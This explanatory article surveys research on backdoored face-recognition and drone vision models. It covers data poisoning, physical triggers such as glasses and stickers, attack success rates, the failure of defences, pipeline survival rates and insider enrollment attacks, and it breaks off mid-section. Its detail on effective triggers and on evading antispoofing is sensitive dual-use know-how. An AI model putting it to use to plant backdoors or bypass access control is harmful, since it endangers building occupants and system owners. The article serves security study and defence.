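# Backdoored AI models in building access systems and military drones

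## How a model can carry a hidden backdoor

Some buildings unlock their doors using a camera and a face-recognition model, which compares the person outside with the stored faces of people who may enter. Some military drones also carry image-recognition models, which find and label people, vehicles or buildings in the drone's video. Both kinds of model learn their task from examples, and an attacker who tampers with the learning can plant a backdoor, often called a "trojan". A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, object or condition.

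A backdoored door lock could work properly for months and then open for a stranger wearing a certain pair of glasses. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, illustrate backdoors with a face-recognition system that identifies anyone in black-framed glasses as the administrator. A backdoored drone could identify vehicles correctly on the test range and then misidentify one over a particular site when an object placed there by the attacker is in view. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program, wrote that hidden triggers had not yet been found in real attacks, but warned against taking that as a guarantee of safety.

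### Learning from examples

An image-recognition model is a long series of calculations that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on images paired with the right answers, called labels, instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like. A training program runs the images through the model, measures how far each output is from its label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the errors are small and, if the examples were good, the model also gives right answers for new images.

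Nothing in this procedure separates honest examples from dishonest ones. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split the total error that training minimizes into two sums:

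$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x), y\big) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the error between them. The tildes mark images that contain the trigger and their labels, which the attacker chooses in the simplest attacks. Someone who doesn't know the data is poisoned trains the model as usual and reduces both sums at once. The model can lower the second sum while barely raising the first, because the trigger almost never appears in ordinary images.

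A trigger is also easy to learn, which helps the attacker. A truck looks different depending on the angle, light and distance, while a simple trigger looks much the same each time and predicts its label perfectly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) builds on earlier findings that neural networks favor the simplest features that predict the answer. Its experiments trained a shallow side branch alongside a deeper main network, and both received error signals of about equal size at the start. As training on poisoned data continued, the side branch fitted the trigger first, and for some attacks its error signal grew to more than a thousand times that of the main network. Without intervention, the main network would eventually have memorized the backdoor too.

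The model learns a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's label, whatever else the image shows. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) locates this shortcut in the model's internal representation of images, where one region produces the attacker's label and the trigger moves an image into that region. Other patterns can do the same, so the attacker's trigger may not be the only one that works.

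*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a backdoor's trigger must be when an attacker poisons a given fraction of the training examples. That fraction is the poisoning rate $\pi$, and the trigger's strength $\alpha$ is roughly how visible it is. The paper's model is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two overlapping clouds, which is simple enough to solve exactly. If the model can only reweigh features it had from the start, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model forms new features as it trains, as modern networks do, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$. The same attacker then needs a trigger only about three times as strong, because training builds a detector for the trigger.

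In this analysis, clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger) changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, because the poison shifts the two honest classes by opposite amounts and, to a first approximation, the gains and losses cancel. A single neuron is far simpler than a face-recognition system, but when Seddik and Seddik trained actual networks on small standard image collections, the networks that formed their own features again needed the weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues in which language models of very different sizes needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents. If that holds generally, a bigger training set protects less than one would expect, because the attacker needs to poison a smaller share of it.

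### The stop sign

The standard example predates this theory. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. The detector sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a public collection of 8,612 images. They copied training images, added a picture about the size of a sticky note to the sign in each copy, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They did not change the detector's design.

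A detector trained without a backdoor classified 90.0% of the signs correctly. A backdoored detector, with a yellow square as its trigger, classified 89.3% correctly on clean images, a drop few buyers would question. When the square was added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. The rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower.

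The averages hide some of the attack's effect on clean images. With the bomb as trigger, overall clean accuracy fell only to 87.1%, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each kind of sign separately against a detector without a backdoor might have become suspicious, but without that comparison they would probably have thought the detector was just mediocre.

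Nearly all these figures come from images that the researchers edited on a computer. They did make one test with a physical trigger, a trigger that exists in front of the sensor. They stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That is one photograph of one sign, with no moving camera and no car. (They took the note down afterwards.)

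Gu and colleagues also examined a detector of this kind that was trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the trigger appeared. In a late layer of the network, they found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was in the image. They then retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might do to adapt a downloaded model. The adapted model's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a counterpart without the backdoor, but it fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The backdoor had survived the retraining, though in a weakened form.

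### What an ordinary test misses

A hypothetical example shows why testing gives so little warning of a backdoor. A company buys a model that classifies faces at its door as staff or strangers. An attacker has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 training photographs, a poisoning rate of 1%. The company tests the model on 10,000 of its own photographs, none of which contains the trigger. The model classifies 9,890 correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.9%. Without the backdoor, it would have classified 9,900 correctly, or 99%. Two unpoisoned training runs could differ by that much, and the company has no unpoisoned version of the model to compare it with.

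The attacker tests the model on a different set of photographs, showing 1,000 strangers who all wear the trigger. The model accepts 950 of them as staff, an attack success rate of 95%. The company could not discover this rate from photographs without the trigger, however many it used. If ten of its 10,000 photographs happened to show a stranger with the trigger, they would add only nine or ten errors. These would lower the score by about a tenth of a percentage point and look like ordinary mistakes.

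Guo and colleagues build this imbalance into their definitions, in which the user holds a clean test set and the attacker holds a triggered one. This imbalance also limits what can serve as a trigger. According to the documentation of TrojAI, the program behind the Reese report, the trigger must be rare where the model normally operates, or the backdoor would activate during testing or daily use and be exposed. For example, a face-recognition backdoor that responded to any glasses would quickly be discovered.

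### Attacks and faults that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a weakness left by accident in normal training, and can use only patterns the model is already vulnerable to. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern first, and training then makes the model respond to it. According to Gao and colleagues, this lets the attacker choose a convenient, inconspicuous trigger that works on any input and tends to be more reliable when the viewpoint or lighting changes. The adversarial example most similar to a backdoor is the universal adversarial patch, a single crafted pattern that fools an untampered model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, though one that usually has a lower success rate.

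A backdoor and a weakness to adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that the program's test teams had to make their models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that contestants' detection tools would not mistake this weakness for a backdoor. Poor training also caused false alarms.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is just another feature in the data. They added hats to training pictures of cats and left every label correct. Afterwards, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat". A model trained on untouched data had a similar weakness, since adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture could make it answer "tennis ball". They conclude that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes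 a planted trigger from a natural feature. This is a problem for anyone inspecting a finished model, but it does not change the definition of a backdoor used here, which requires that somebody planted it.

Ordinary poisoning is much easier to detect than a backdoor, which barely changes a model's measured accuracy. Ordinary poisoning is meant to make the model worse for everybody, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that such damage usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy.

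A conventional software backdoor is code, such as a secret password written into a login program, and a programmer who reads the code can find it. An attacker could try something similar with a neural network by attaching a second network that detects the trigger. Gu and colleagues rule this out in their setting because the customer specifies the network's design and would notice an extra part. The same weights must therefore detect the trigger and perform the network's normal task. The customer receives them as a file of numbers in which no single line means "open for these glasses". Model files can also carry conventional malicious code. Reese and colleagues mention cases from a public model repository in which the files could do harm without a trigger. Removing such code would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

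### Where an attacker could act

A model passes through many hands before it reaches a door or a drone, and researchers have described attacks at each of these points:

- An attacker who supplies or alters some of the training data can plant a backdoor in a model that an honest team then trains.
- A contractor or cloud service that trains a model for a customer controls every step of the process and need only hand back weights that pass the customer's test.
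- A developer who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it may inherit a backdoor from the original, as the Swedish signs showed.
- Anyone who can edit the finished model file, in storage or on its way to the user, can change the weights directly and leave the training data clean.
- An attacker can also corrupt the memory of the device or chip that runs the model, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe research in which changing a single bit was enough.

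Gao and colleagues also identify a point of attack in the shared software libraries that most developers build on. An attacker there does not need to see anyone's data and could reach the largest number of victims.

Each of these routes gives the attacker only half of what the attack requires. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The attacker must get access to the model or its data before deployment, unless the attack corrupts a chip's memory, which can happen while the model is running. The attacker must then control whether the trigger is present when the model is used. According to the TrojAI documentation, the trigger can instead be something that occurs naturally, provided it appears only at times when the attacker already knows what the model should do.

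The second requirement is much easier to meet at a door than against a drone. An intruder at a door can wear the trigger, walk up close to a fixed camera and choose the time. Someone attacking a drone has to get the trigger into view of a moving camera, on a flight that someone else planned, with no control over the camera's height or angle.

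## Face recognition that admits whoever wears the trigger

The standard example of a backdoored access system comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). In it, a hypothetical company replaces its staff badges with face recognition, and an attacker adds a few mislabeled photographs to the model's training data. The model then identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as an employee with access to most of the rooms in the building.

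Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, sees none of the clean training data, and can only add a small number of images with labels of the attacker's choosing. They called these the weakest assumptions in poisoning research at the time. They argued that one dishonest member of the team that collects and labels a company's photographs could add the images.

### Glasses as a key

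The tests used about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. A model trained on clean frames identified the right person 97.8% of the time. In the simplest attack, the trigger was a single photograph, and the attacker added five slightly altered copies of it to the training data, labeled as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the model misidentified the photograph and every new copy with a little noise added. This is mostly evidence that a model can memorize a picture, because a fresh photograph of the same person would differ from the original far more than those copies did.

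Glasses are a harder trigger because the model has to respond to them on any face. When the researchers digitally pasted sunglasses onto faces, 57 poisoned images (about one in ten thousand training images) gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, and a different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor. In a stealthier version, where the glasses in the poisoned images were too faint to notice easily, 57 images with large black-framed glasses gave a success rate of only 7.25%. Purple sunglasses, which cover more of the area around the eyes, required about a tenth as many poisoned images as the black frames.

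In small tests, the researchers photographed five friends in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses, from five angles in each pair, for a total of 50 pictures. They poisoned the training data with photographs of four of the friends, plus edited images, and tested the model on the fifth, whose face was not in the training data. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the model misidentified two of the five people as the target in every photograph. For the other three, some photographs still did not match the target, even with 200 poisoned images.

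Reading glasses were a less effective trigger. With 80 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on at least 20% of the photographs of each person. Chen and colleagues considered this a severe threat because everybody had at least one angle that worked. An intruder at a real door would have to find that angle, so the threat might be less severe in practice.

They also tried three defenses, and none stopped the attack. Counting the images of each person did not expose the poisoning, because the counts already varied widely in the clean data. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average removed none of the poisoned images. For the third defense, they took a model trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made some of the digital attacks harder but gave no extra protection against the real glasses.

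### Seven everyday objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test with real objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects anyone can buy. They then took three standard network designs already trained on other faces and adapted them to recognize the volunteers, poisoning a quarter of the training images. The table gives the attack success rate for each design and the lowest clean accuracy among the three. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99% to 100%.

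| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63% |

Sunglasses and the bandana worked well with almost no side effects on VGG16 and ResNet50. The stickers and temporary tattoos also worked, but on some designs they lowered clean accuracy by up to ten points, which a buyer who expected 99% would notice. Earrings were a poor trigger on every design. They worked 85% of the time on DenseNet, but that model misidentified more than a third of ordinary faces.

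The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and still worked, so size does not explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the objects digitally. An earring placed on the face worked 99% of the time. Moving a bandana off the face cut its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving sunglasses off the face cut theirs from 99% to 81%. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced its answer also showed that the model relied on the middle of the face and made little use of the edges. The area around a face is little help in recognizing it, so a face-recognition model tends to ignore that area, which makes a trigger there hard to teach.

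Although a poisoning rate of 25% is far higher than one image in ten thousand, it amounted to only about 140 poisoned photographs because the training set had roughly 430 clean ones. Chen and colleagues needed a similar number, from a few dozen to a few hundred. Both results fit the later evidence from language models that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker. They added 65 public figures to the ten volunteers and made one of the public figures the target, but let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the success rate fell to 85% for stickers and 68% for tape. In another test, they poisoned the data with photographs to which sunglasses and bandanas had been digitally added, and real ones then activated the backdoor.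 Chen and colleagues had also needed some real photographs in the poisoned data, so the attack now looked easier.

These success rates are limited as evidence about intruders, though, because the volunteers who wore the objects in the tests were also on the model's list, and the poisoned data contained other photographs of them in the same objects. The tests therefore show one person on the list passing for another. Chen and colleagues had kept each test person out of the training data, and their results varied much more.

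The defenses of the time did badly. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for a small change that would push any picture to the same answer. It flagged 60% of the models with a sticker backdoor, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with tattoos or a bandana. Two other methods looked for poisoned images in the training data and found around half of them or fewer. Removing the images that one of these methods flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. A fourth method checks pictures as they arrive, and it caught 11% to 41% of those with a trigger. Wenger and colleagues traced part of the failure to an assumption that pictures with a trigger activate different units in the network from clean ones. When the triggers were real objects, the two sets of units overlapped heavily.

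Later results were more mixed. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports that, in a face recognition model with 500 people, one standard clean-up method cut the success rate of a plain backdoor from 83% to 11%, and another cut it to 3%. Identifying the trigger is harder. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), Raj, Pal and Arora had the right object among their five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

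### Smiles, filters and makeup

A guard can ask a visitor to take off sunglasses that serve as a trigger. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) looked for triggers that a guard could not remove, and tried changes to the face itself.

The first set of triggers consisted of filters from a popular phone app that make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. These only matter where people submit digital pictures, such as profile photographs on a dating site. With ten celebrities on the list and 15% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% for the makeup filter to 95% for the younger face. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed just above 90%.

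The second set of triggers, which would matter at a door or a border gate, consisted of natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. At a poisoning rate of 50%, a smile succeeded 90% of the time and the other three between 60% and 80%. But each rate comes from just ten test pictures. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate from 33% to 50%, the success rate for narrowed eyes fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one picture. The experiment shows that a network can learn to treat an expression as a trigger, but it used too few pictures to establish how reliably such triggers work.

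A smile would also be too common a trigger for a building's access system, because employees smile at cameras. A particular style of makeup is rarer, and later researchers have studied it as a trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes face-recognition backdoors that respond to subtle makeup, and it treats the makeup's natural look as the main obstacle to detection.

### How exactly the trigger must be reproduced

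A person at a door cannot place a trigger as precisely as a computer can. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how much this matters. They took a published backdoored model that recognizes 2,622 people and has a small colored square near the edge of the picture as its trigger. They shifted, resized, rotated, recolored and partly covered the square, and recorded how often the model still gave the attacker's answer.

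With the trigger intact, the attack succeeded on about 89% of pictures of people on the list and on nearly all pictures of strangers. It may have worked better on strangers because their faces matched no known identity that could offset the trigger's effect. That is worrying for a building, because intruders are usually strangers.

Misplacing the square or covering part of it reduced the attack's success the most. Shrinking it reduced success much more than enlarging it. Hiding the inner part or the upper left reduced success more than hiding the same amount elsewhere. Changes in sharpness made almost no difference, and higher contrast helped the attack. Changes too slight for a person to see never brought the success rate below half. The attack therefore tolerated small errors, but an intruder would still have to get the square's size and position roughly right.

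Pasquini and Böhme then printed the square and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those for squares inserted by computer, although the model was usually less confident and results varied between people. Unlike an intruder, the volunteers could see themselves on a screen, with a red frame marking where the square should go. The researchers also warned that they had studied only a few powerful backdoored models. Glasses largely solve the placement problem because the nose and ears hold them in the same position every time.

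### Fixed lists and face embeddings

The models in all these experiments chose among a fixed list of people. A model for $K$ people has one output per person. It computes the scores $F_1(x), \dots, F_K(x)$ for a picture $x$ and picks the person with the highest score, sometimes only if that score passes a threshold. Adding an employee means adding an output and training the model again.

Most commercial systems work differently. Their model turns each face into a face embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. At enrollment, when an authorized person's face is first recorded, the system stores that person's embedding $e$. When somebody later stands at the door, the system computes a new embedding $f(x)$ and accepts the person if

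$$\cos\big(f(x), e\big) > \delta$$

The cosine measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold for a match is $\delta$. Adding a new employee only requires storing a new embedding, without changing the model.

This difference makes the story of the glasses and the badge reader less plausible, because the attacker in that story labels poisoned photographs with the name of an employee who can enter most rooms. A company that buys an embedding model doesn't train it, so it has no training set for its staff to poison. The attacker would have to poison the vendor's data instead. But the vendor trained the model on other people long before the company enrolled anyone, so the model has no output for the employee the attacker wants to impersonate.

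If the attacker does reach the vendor's data and labels pictures of people in certain glasses as a celebrity who appears in the training set, the finished model might give everyone in those glasses an embedding close to the celebrity's. That would not open the company's door unless an enrolled person's embedding happened to be nearby. The early results still apply to systems that a company trains on its own employees and retrains when somebody joins. For other systems, they show only that a face network can learn to give an ordinary object more weight than the wearer's face.

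In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) designed what they believed was the first backdoor attack on systems that can enroll new people without retraining. Their network compares two pictures and classifies them as showing the same person or different people. They trained it to report a match whenever either picture showed the attacker, so the attacker's face was the trigger. The attacker could then impersonate any enrolled person, including someone enrolled after the attack.

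The researchers tested this with three of their own faces as triggers, each against 5,749 enrolled people whom the network had not seen in training. A single attempt succeeded 56% to 79% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 85% to 98% at a rate of 3%. Three attempts at the 3% rate raised success to about 99%. The same faces got past an unpoisoned network less than 2% of the time. Poisoning lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 94.5% by less than 1.5 percentage points.

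The result removes the fixed list, but it assumes an attacker with full control of training, such as a dishonest company that trains models for others. The backdoor was in the network's final layers, which learn to compare two faces, and the part that produces the embeddings did not change. A system that compares embeddings with the cosine formula has no such layers, so the attacker would have to tamper with the embeddings themselves. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in the part of a network that turns faces into numbers, but it was tested on judgments of age, race and emotion, not on identity.

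### Poisoning the enrolled face

Embedding systems also match later faces against whatever image was recorded at enrollment, a weakness that fixed-list experiments could not reveal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, used special lighting to leave a pattern in the camera's picture while an employee enrolled. An attacker could later appear under similar lighting and pass for that employee. With up to three attempts, the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation but no more than 40% with real lights and cameras.

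Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that poisoning a deployed system's training data is seldom realistic, because outsiders rarely have access to it. In their attack, a dishonest insider enrolls while wearing a specially designed object on the face, and anyone wearing the same object can match the stored embedding. The attack works because face models rely on a small part of the face to tell people apart. When the object covers that part, the model produces similar embeddings for different wearers. This agrees with Wenger and colleagues' finding about the trigger's position.

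In digital tests on six face models, the attack succeeded every time on the model the researchers had designed the object for. On the other five, it succeeded between 52% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the photographs. Without the object, strangers matched less than 2% of the time. The researchers also tested five commercial face-recognition services and three devices. Some of these physical tests reached 100% success, including tests on devices with antispoofing, which checks that the camera sees a live face. The researchers reported the results to the vendors.

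Chen, Shen and colleagues call this a backdoor, although the attacker alters an entry in the database of enrolled faces, not the model itself. The object exploits an existing weakness in the model, much as an adversarial example does, so inspecting the model would not reveal the attack. Supervising enrollment would help more, since a receptionist can see that a new employee has something stuck to their face. In the researchers' survey, people who used face recognition said they were rarely supervised when they enrolled.

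## A complete face-recognition entry system with one backdoored part

Most of the experiments so far gave a recognition model a picture of a face and recorded its output. An entry system must first find the face in the camera's picture, straighten it and check that it belongs to a live person, using separate models for some of these steps. A trigger that works on one model may not get past the others, but each extra model could also contain a backdoor.

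### From the camera to the lock

A typical system works in five stages:

1. In detection, a model draws a box around the face and marks landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. In alignment, the system uses the landmarks to rotate and resize the face, so that the eyes are always in the same two places.
3. In antispoofing, a second model judges whether the camera sees a live face or a fake, such as a photograph or a screen, and the system rejects fakes.
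4. In embedding, a third model turns the aligned face into a face embedding.
5. In matching, the system compares this embedding with the stored ones and unlocks the door if the cosine is above the threshold.

Detection, antispoofing and embedding use trained models, so each could contain a backdoor. Alignment and matching are fixed calculations with nothing to train. When somebody enrolls, the system runs the same first four stages and stores the embedding. The company that assembles the system may get its three models from three suppliers, and an attacker might be able to compromise only one of them.

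### One backdoor at a time

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured how a single backdoored model affects a whole system. The researchers, at the French technology company Thales and the research institute Inria, combined two detectors, two antispoofing models and five embedding models into 20 systems. They tried 15 attack scenarios, and in nearly all of them the attacker could only poison training data. Their test set had 4,096 pictures of 256 people, with equal numbers of live and fake faces, and they added the triggers by computer.

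When the backdoored models were tested alone, the best attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on detectors and 99.9% to 100% of the time on antispoofing models. The best backdoored embedding models matched any two people who had the trigger. The backdoors barely changed accuracy on clean pictures.

For whole systems, Le Roux and colleagues defined a survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate} = d \times a \times m$$

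Here $d$ is roughly the share of triggered faces that the detector finds, and $a$ is the share of those that the antispoofing model accepts as live. The researchers then paired the remaining faces so that each pair showed two different people with the same trigger, and $m$ is the share of pairs that the system matched. Each rate covers only faces that passed the previous stage, so the product is the share that passes all three.

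In one scenario, the backdoor was in the embedding model and the trigger was a small patch in the corner of the face. The survival rate was

$$0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 = 0.198$$

The backdoor itself worked almost perfectly, but the attack failed four times out of five because the untampered antispoofing model rejected most of the faces before they reached the embedding model.

The table gives more results for the same system. The "whole-face pattern" is a faint wave that the researchers digitally laid over the face. The last row shows an attack on a system with no backdoor.

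| Backdoored model | Trigger and effect | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Embedding | Whole-face pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Detector | Small patch, landmarks shift | 99.6% | 35.2% | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Detector | Whole-face pattern, landmarks shift | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
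| Detector | Wave pattern alone, taken for a face | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Antispoofing | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofing | Whole-face pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| None | Mask at enrollment | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The antispoofing model stopped most of the patches although nobody had trained it to detect backdoors. It had been trained to detect fake faces, and a square digitally pasted onto a face may look like a sign of a fake. It seems to have accepted about 96% of live faces without a trigger. The published tables label this figure a rejection rate, but a system that rejected 96% of real people would be unusable. The other antispoofing model let through about the same share of patches, so the result does not depend on using one particular model.

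The whole-face pattern got past antispoofing much more often, but it is much less practical for an intruder, who would have to reproduce a faint wave across their own face.

Le Roux and colleagues also added a model that checks picture quality, as some real systems do. The model passed 90% of the faces with a patch, and the survival rate of the patch attack rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An extra filter cannot make a later stage accept faces it would otherwise have rejected, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, and the increase is weak evidence about the effect of quality checks.

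### A detector that misplaces the eyes

The backdoor with the highest survival rate in the table was in the detector, which locates faces but does not identify them. When the trigger was present, the detector still found the face but put the landmarks in the wrong places, as if the person had tilted their head. The alignment step then corrected for this nonexistent tilt and passed on a crooked face.

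The later models had never seen such crooked faces in training. The antispoofing model accepted nearly all of them as live, and the embedding model gave different people such similar embeddings that 98.3% of the pairs matched. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the faces fall outside the narrow range of shapes those models had learned to handle. The pattern itself probably contributed too, because a patch that shifted the landmarks in the same way gave a survival rate of only 28.9%.

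The 93.4% also depends heavily on the choice of antispoofing model. Ten of the 20 systems used AENet, and in those the attack's survival rate was between 82% and 94%. The other ten used MobileNetV2, which accepted only about 2% of the crooked faces, and the survival rate was between 0.7% and 1.6%. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored model is enough to take over an entire system. Their tables support this for some combinations of models, but an attacker who poisoned only the detector would need to know, or guess, which antispoofing model came after it.

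A different backdoor made the detector report a face where there was only a pattern that looked printed. The rest of the system then processed the pattern as a face. Two copies of the same pattern have similar embeddings, so the unmodified embedding model matched them almost every time.

### Why the attacker needs an insider

The survival rate measures whether two people with the same trigger match each other. Such a match opens a door only if one of them has enrolled with the trigger. Nearly all of these attacks therefore need an insider, an authorized person who wears or holds the trigger while the system records their face. Afterwards, anyone with the same trigger can enter as that person.

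The insider's enrollment solves the attacker's problem with embedding models, which have no output for any particular employee. Poisoning trains the model to give every triggered face an embedding in one small region. Normally no enrolled person has an embedding there, so the trigger matches nobody. Enrolling the insider adds one for triggered faces to match.

The formula counts detection and antispoofing only once, for the intruder, although the insider must also pass both stages. That is reasonable if the insider can keep trying until the system accepts the picture. If the insider had only one attempt, the patch attack would succeed about 4% of the time, because both people would have to get past an antispoofing model that rejects four patches out of five.

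An insider who enrolls with a trigger has to act only once, and any number of people can then enter without the insider's help, whereas an insider who holds the door open has to be there each time. Chen, Shen and colleagues, who studied enrollment attacks on untampered models, imagine a student who enrolls in disguise at a university and sells copies of the trigger. The entry log would presumably show the student's name each time a buyer entered, which would put the student at risk and give investigators a clue.

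They also tested how much the insider contributes by comparing their attack with one in which the insider enrolled normally and only the intruder wore a specially designed object. On a model that the attacker had not been able to study, the attack succeeded as little as 0.2% of the time when only the intruder wore the object, compared with 98% when both people did. Hiding the same features on both people is much easier than making one person look like another whose face is uncovered.

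Researchers disagree about how much control over training an attacker needs. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) studied systems that can enroll people who were not in the training data. They found that older attacks, which worked on models with a fixed list of people, did badly on these systems. They changed the error measure that training minimizes so that the model learned the backdoor while still recognizing ordinary faces. They tested the attack with digital and physical triggers.

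To change the error measure, an attacker must run the training or tamper with its software. Le Roux and colleagues planted the backdoor in all five of their embedding models with poisoned data alone. They kept the usual method for training such models and gave the poisoned pictures a false identity. The false labels also mattered. When they added the patch only to pictures of one person and left every label correct, the backdoored model in the table's system matched just 4.1% of the pairs.

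### Master faces

An attacker would prefer a trigger that matches everyone who enrolled normally, because it requires no insider. Researchers call this a master-face attack. Le Roux and colleagues tried several versions, including some in which the attacker controlled the training, and none succeeded more than 15.2% of the time. The attack succeeded most often on the models that had learned ordinary faces least well.

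Guo and colleagues had achieved success rates mostly above 90% at a poisoning rate of 3%, but their backdoor was in trained layers that classify the difference between the lists of numbers representing two faces. These layers can learn an exception, such as accepting any pair that includes the attacker.

When a system compares embeddings by their cosine instead, geometry limits what the attacker can do. Suppose that $n$ enrolled people have completely unrelated embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, so that the cosine between any two of them is 0. For any single embedding $v$,

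$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(v, e_i) \le 1$$

If $v$ matches all $n$ people, every cosine is above the threshold $\delta$, so $n\delta^2 < 1$ and therefore $n < 1/\delta^2$. Chen, Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 in their digital tests, which gives a limit of eight people, regardless of the company's size. Real embeddings are not perfectly unrelated, so the true limit is less strict. But training pushes different people's embeddings apart, and a master face would need them to be close together.

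The older network was also less accurate. It scored 94.5% without a backdoor, while the untampered embedding models of Le Roux and colleagues scored 98.9% to 99.8% on the same face dataset. The older attack does have an advantage in that its trigger is the attacker's own live face, so an antispoofing model would have nothing unusual to reject, but its designers did not test this in a complete system.

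### Photographs that pass as live faces

A backdoor in the antispoofing model might not need an insider either. An attacker could hold up a photograph of a real employee with the trigger added. If the antispoofing model accepted it as live, the untampered embedding model might recognize the employee, since the photograph shows that person.

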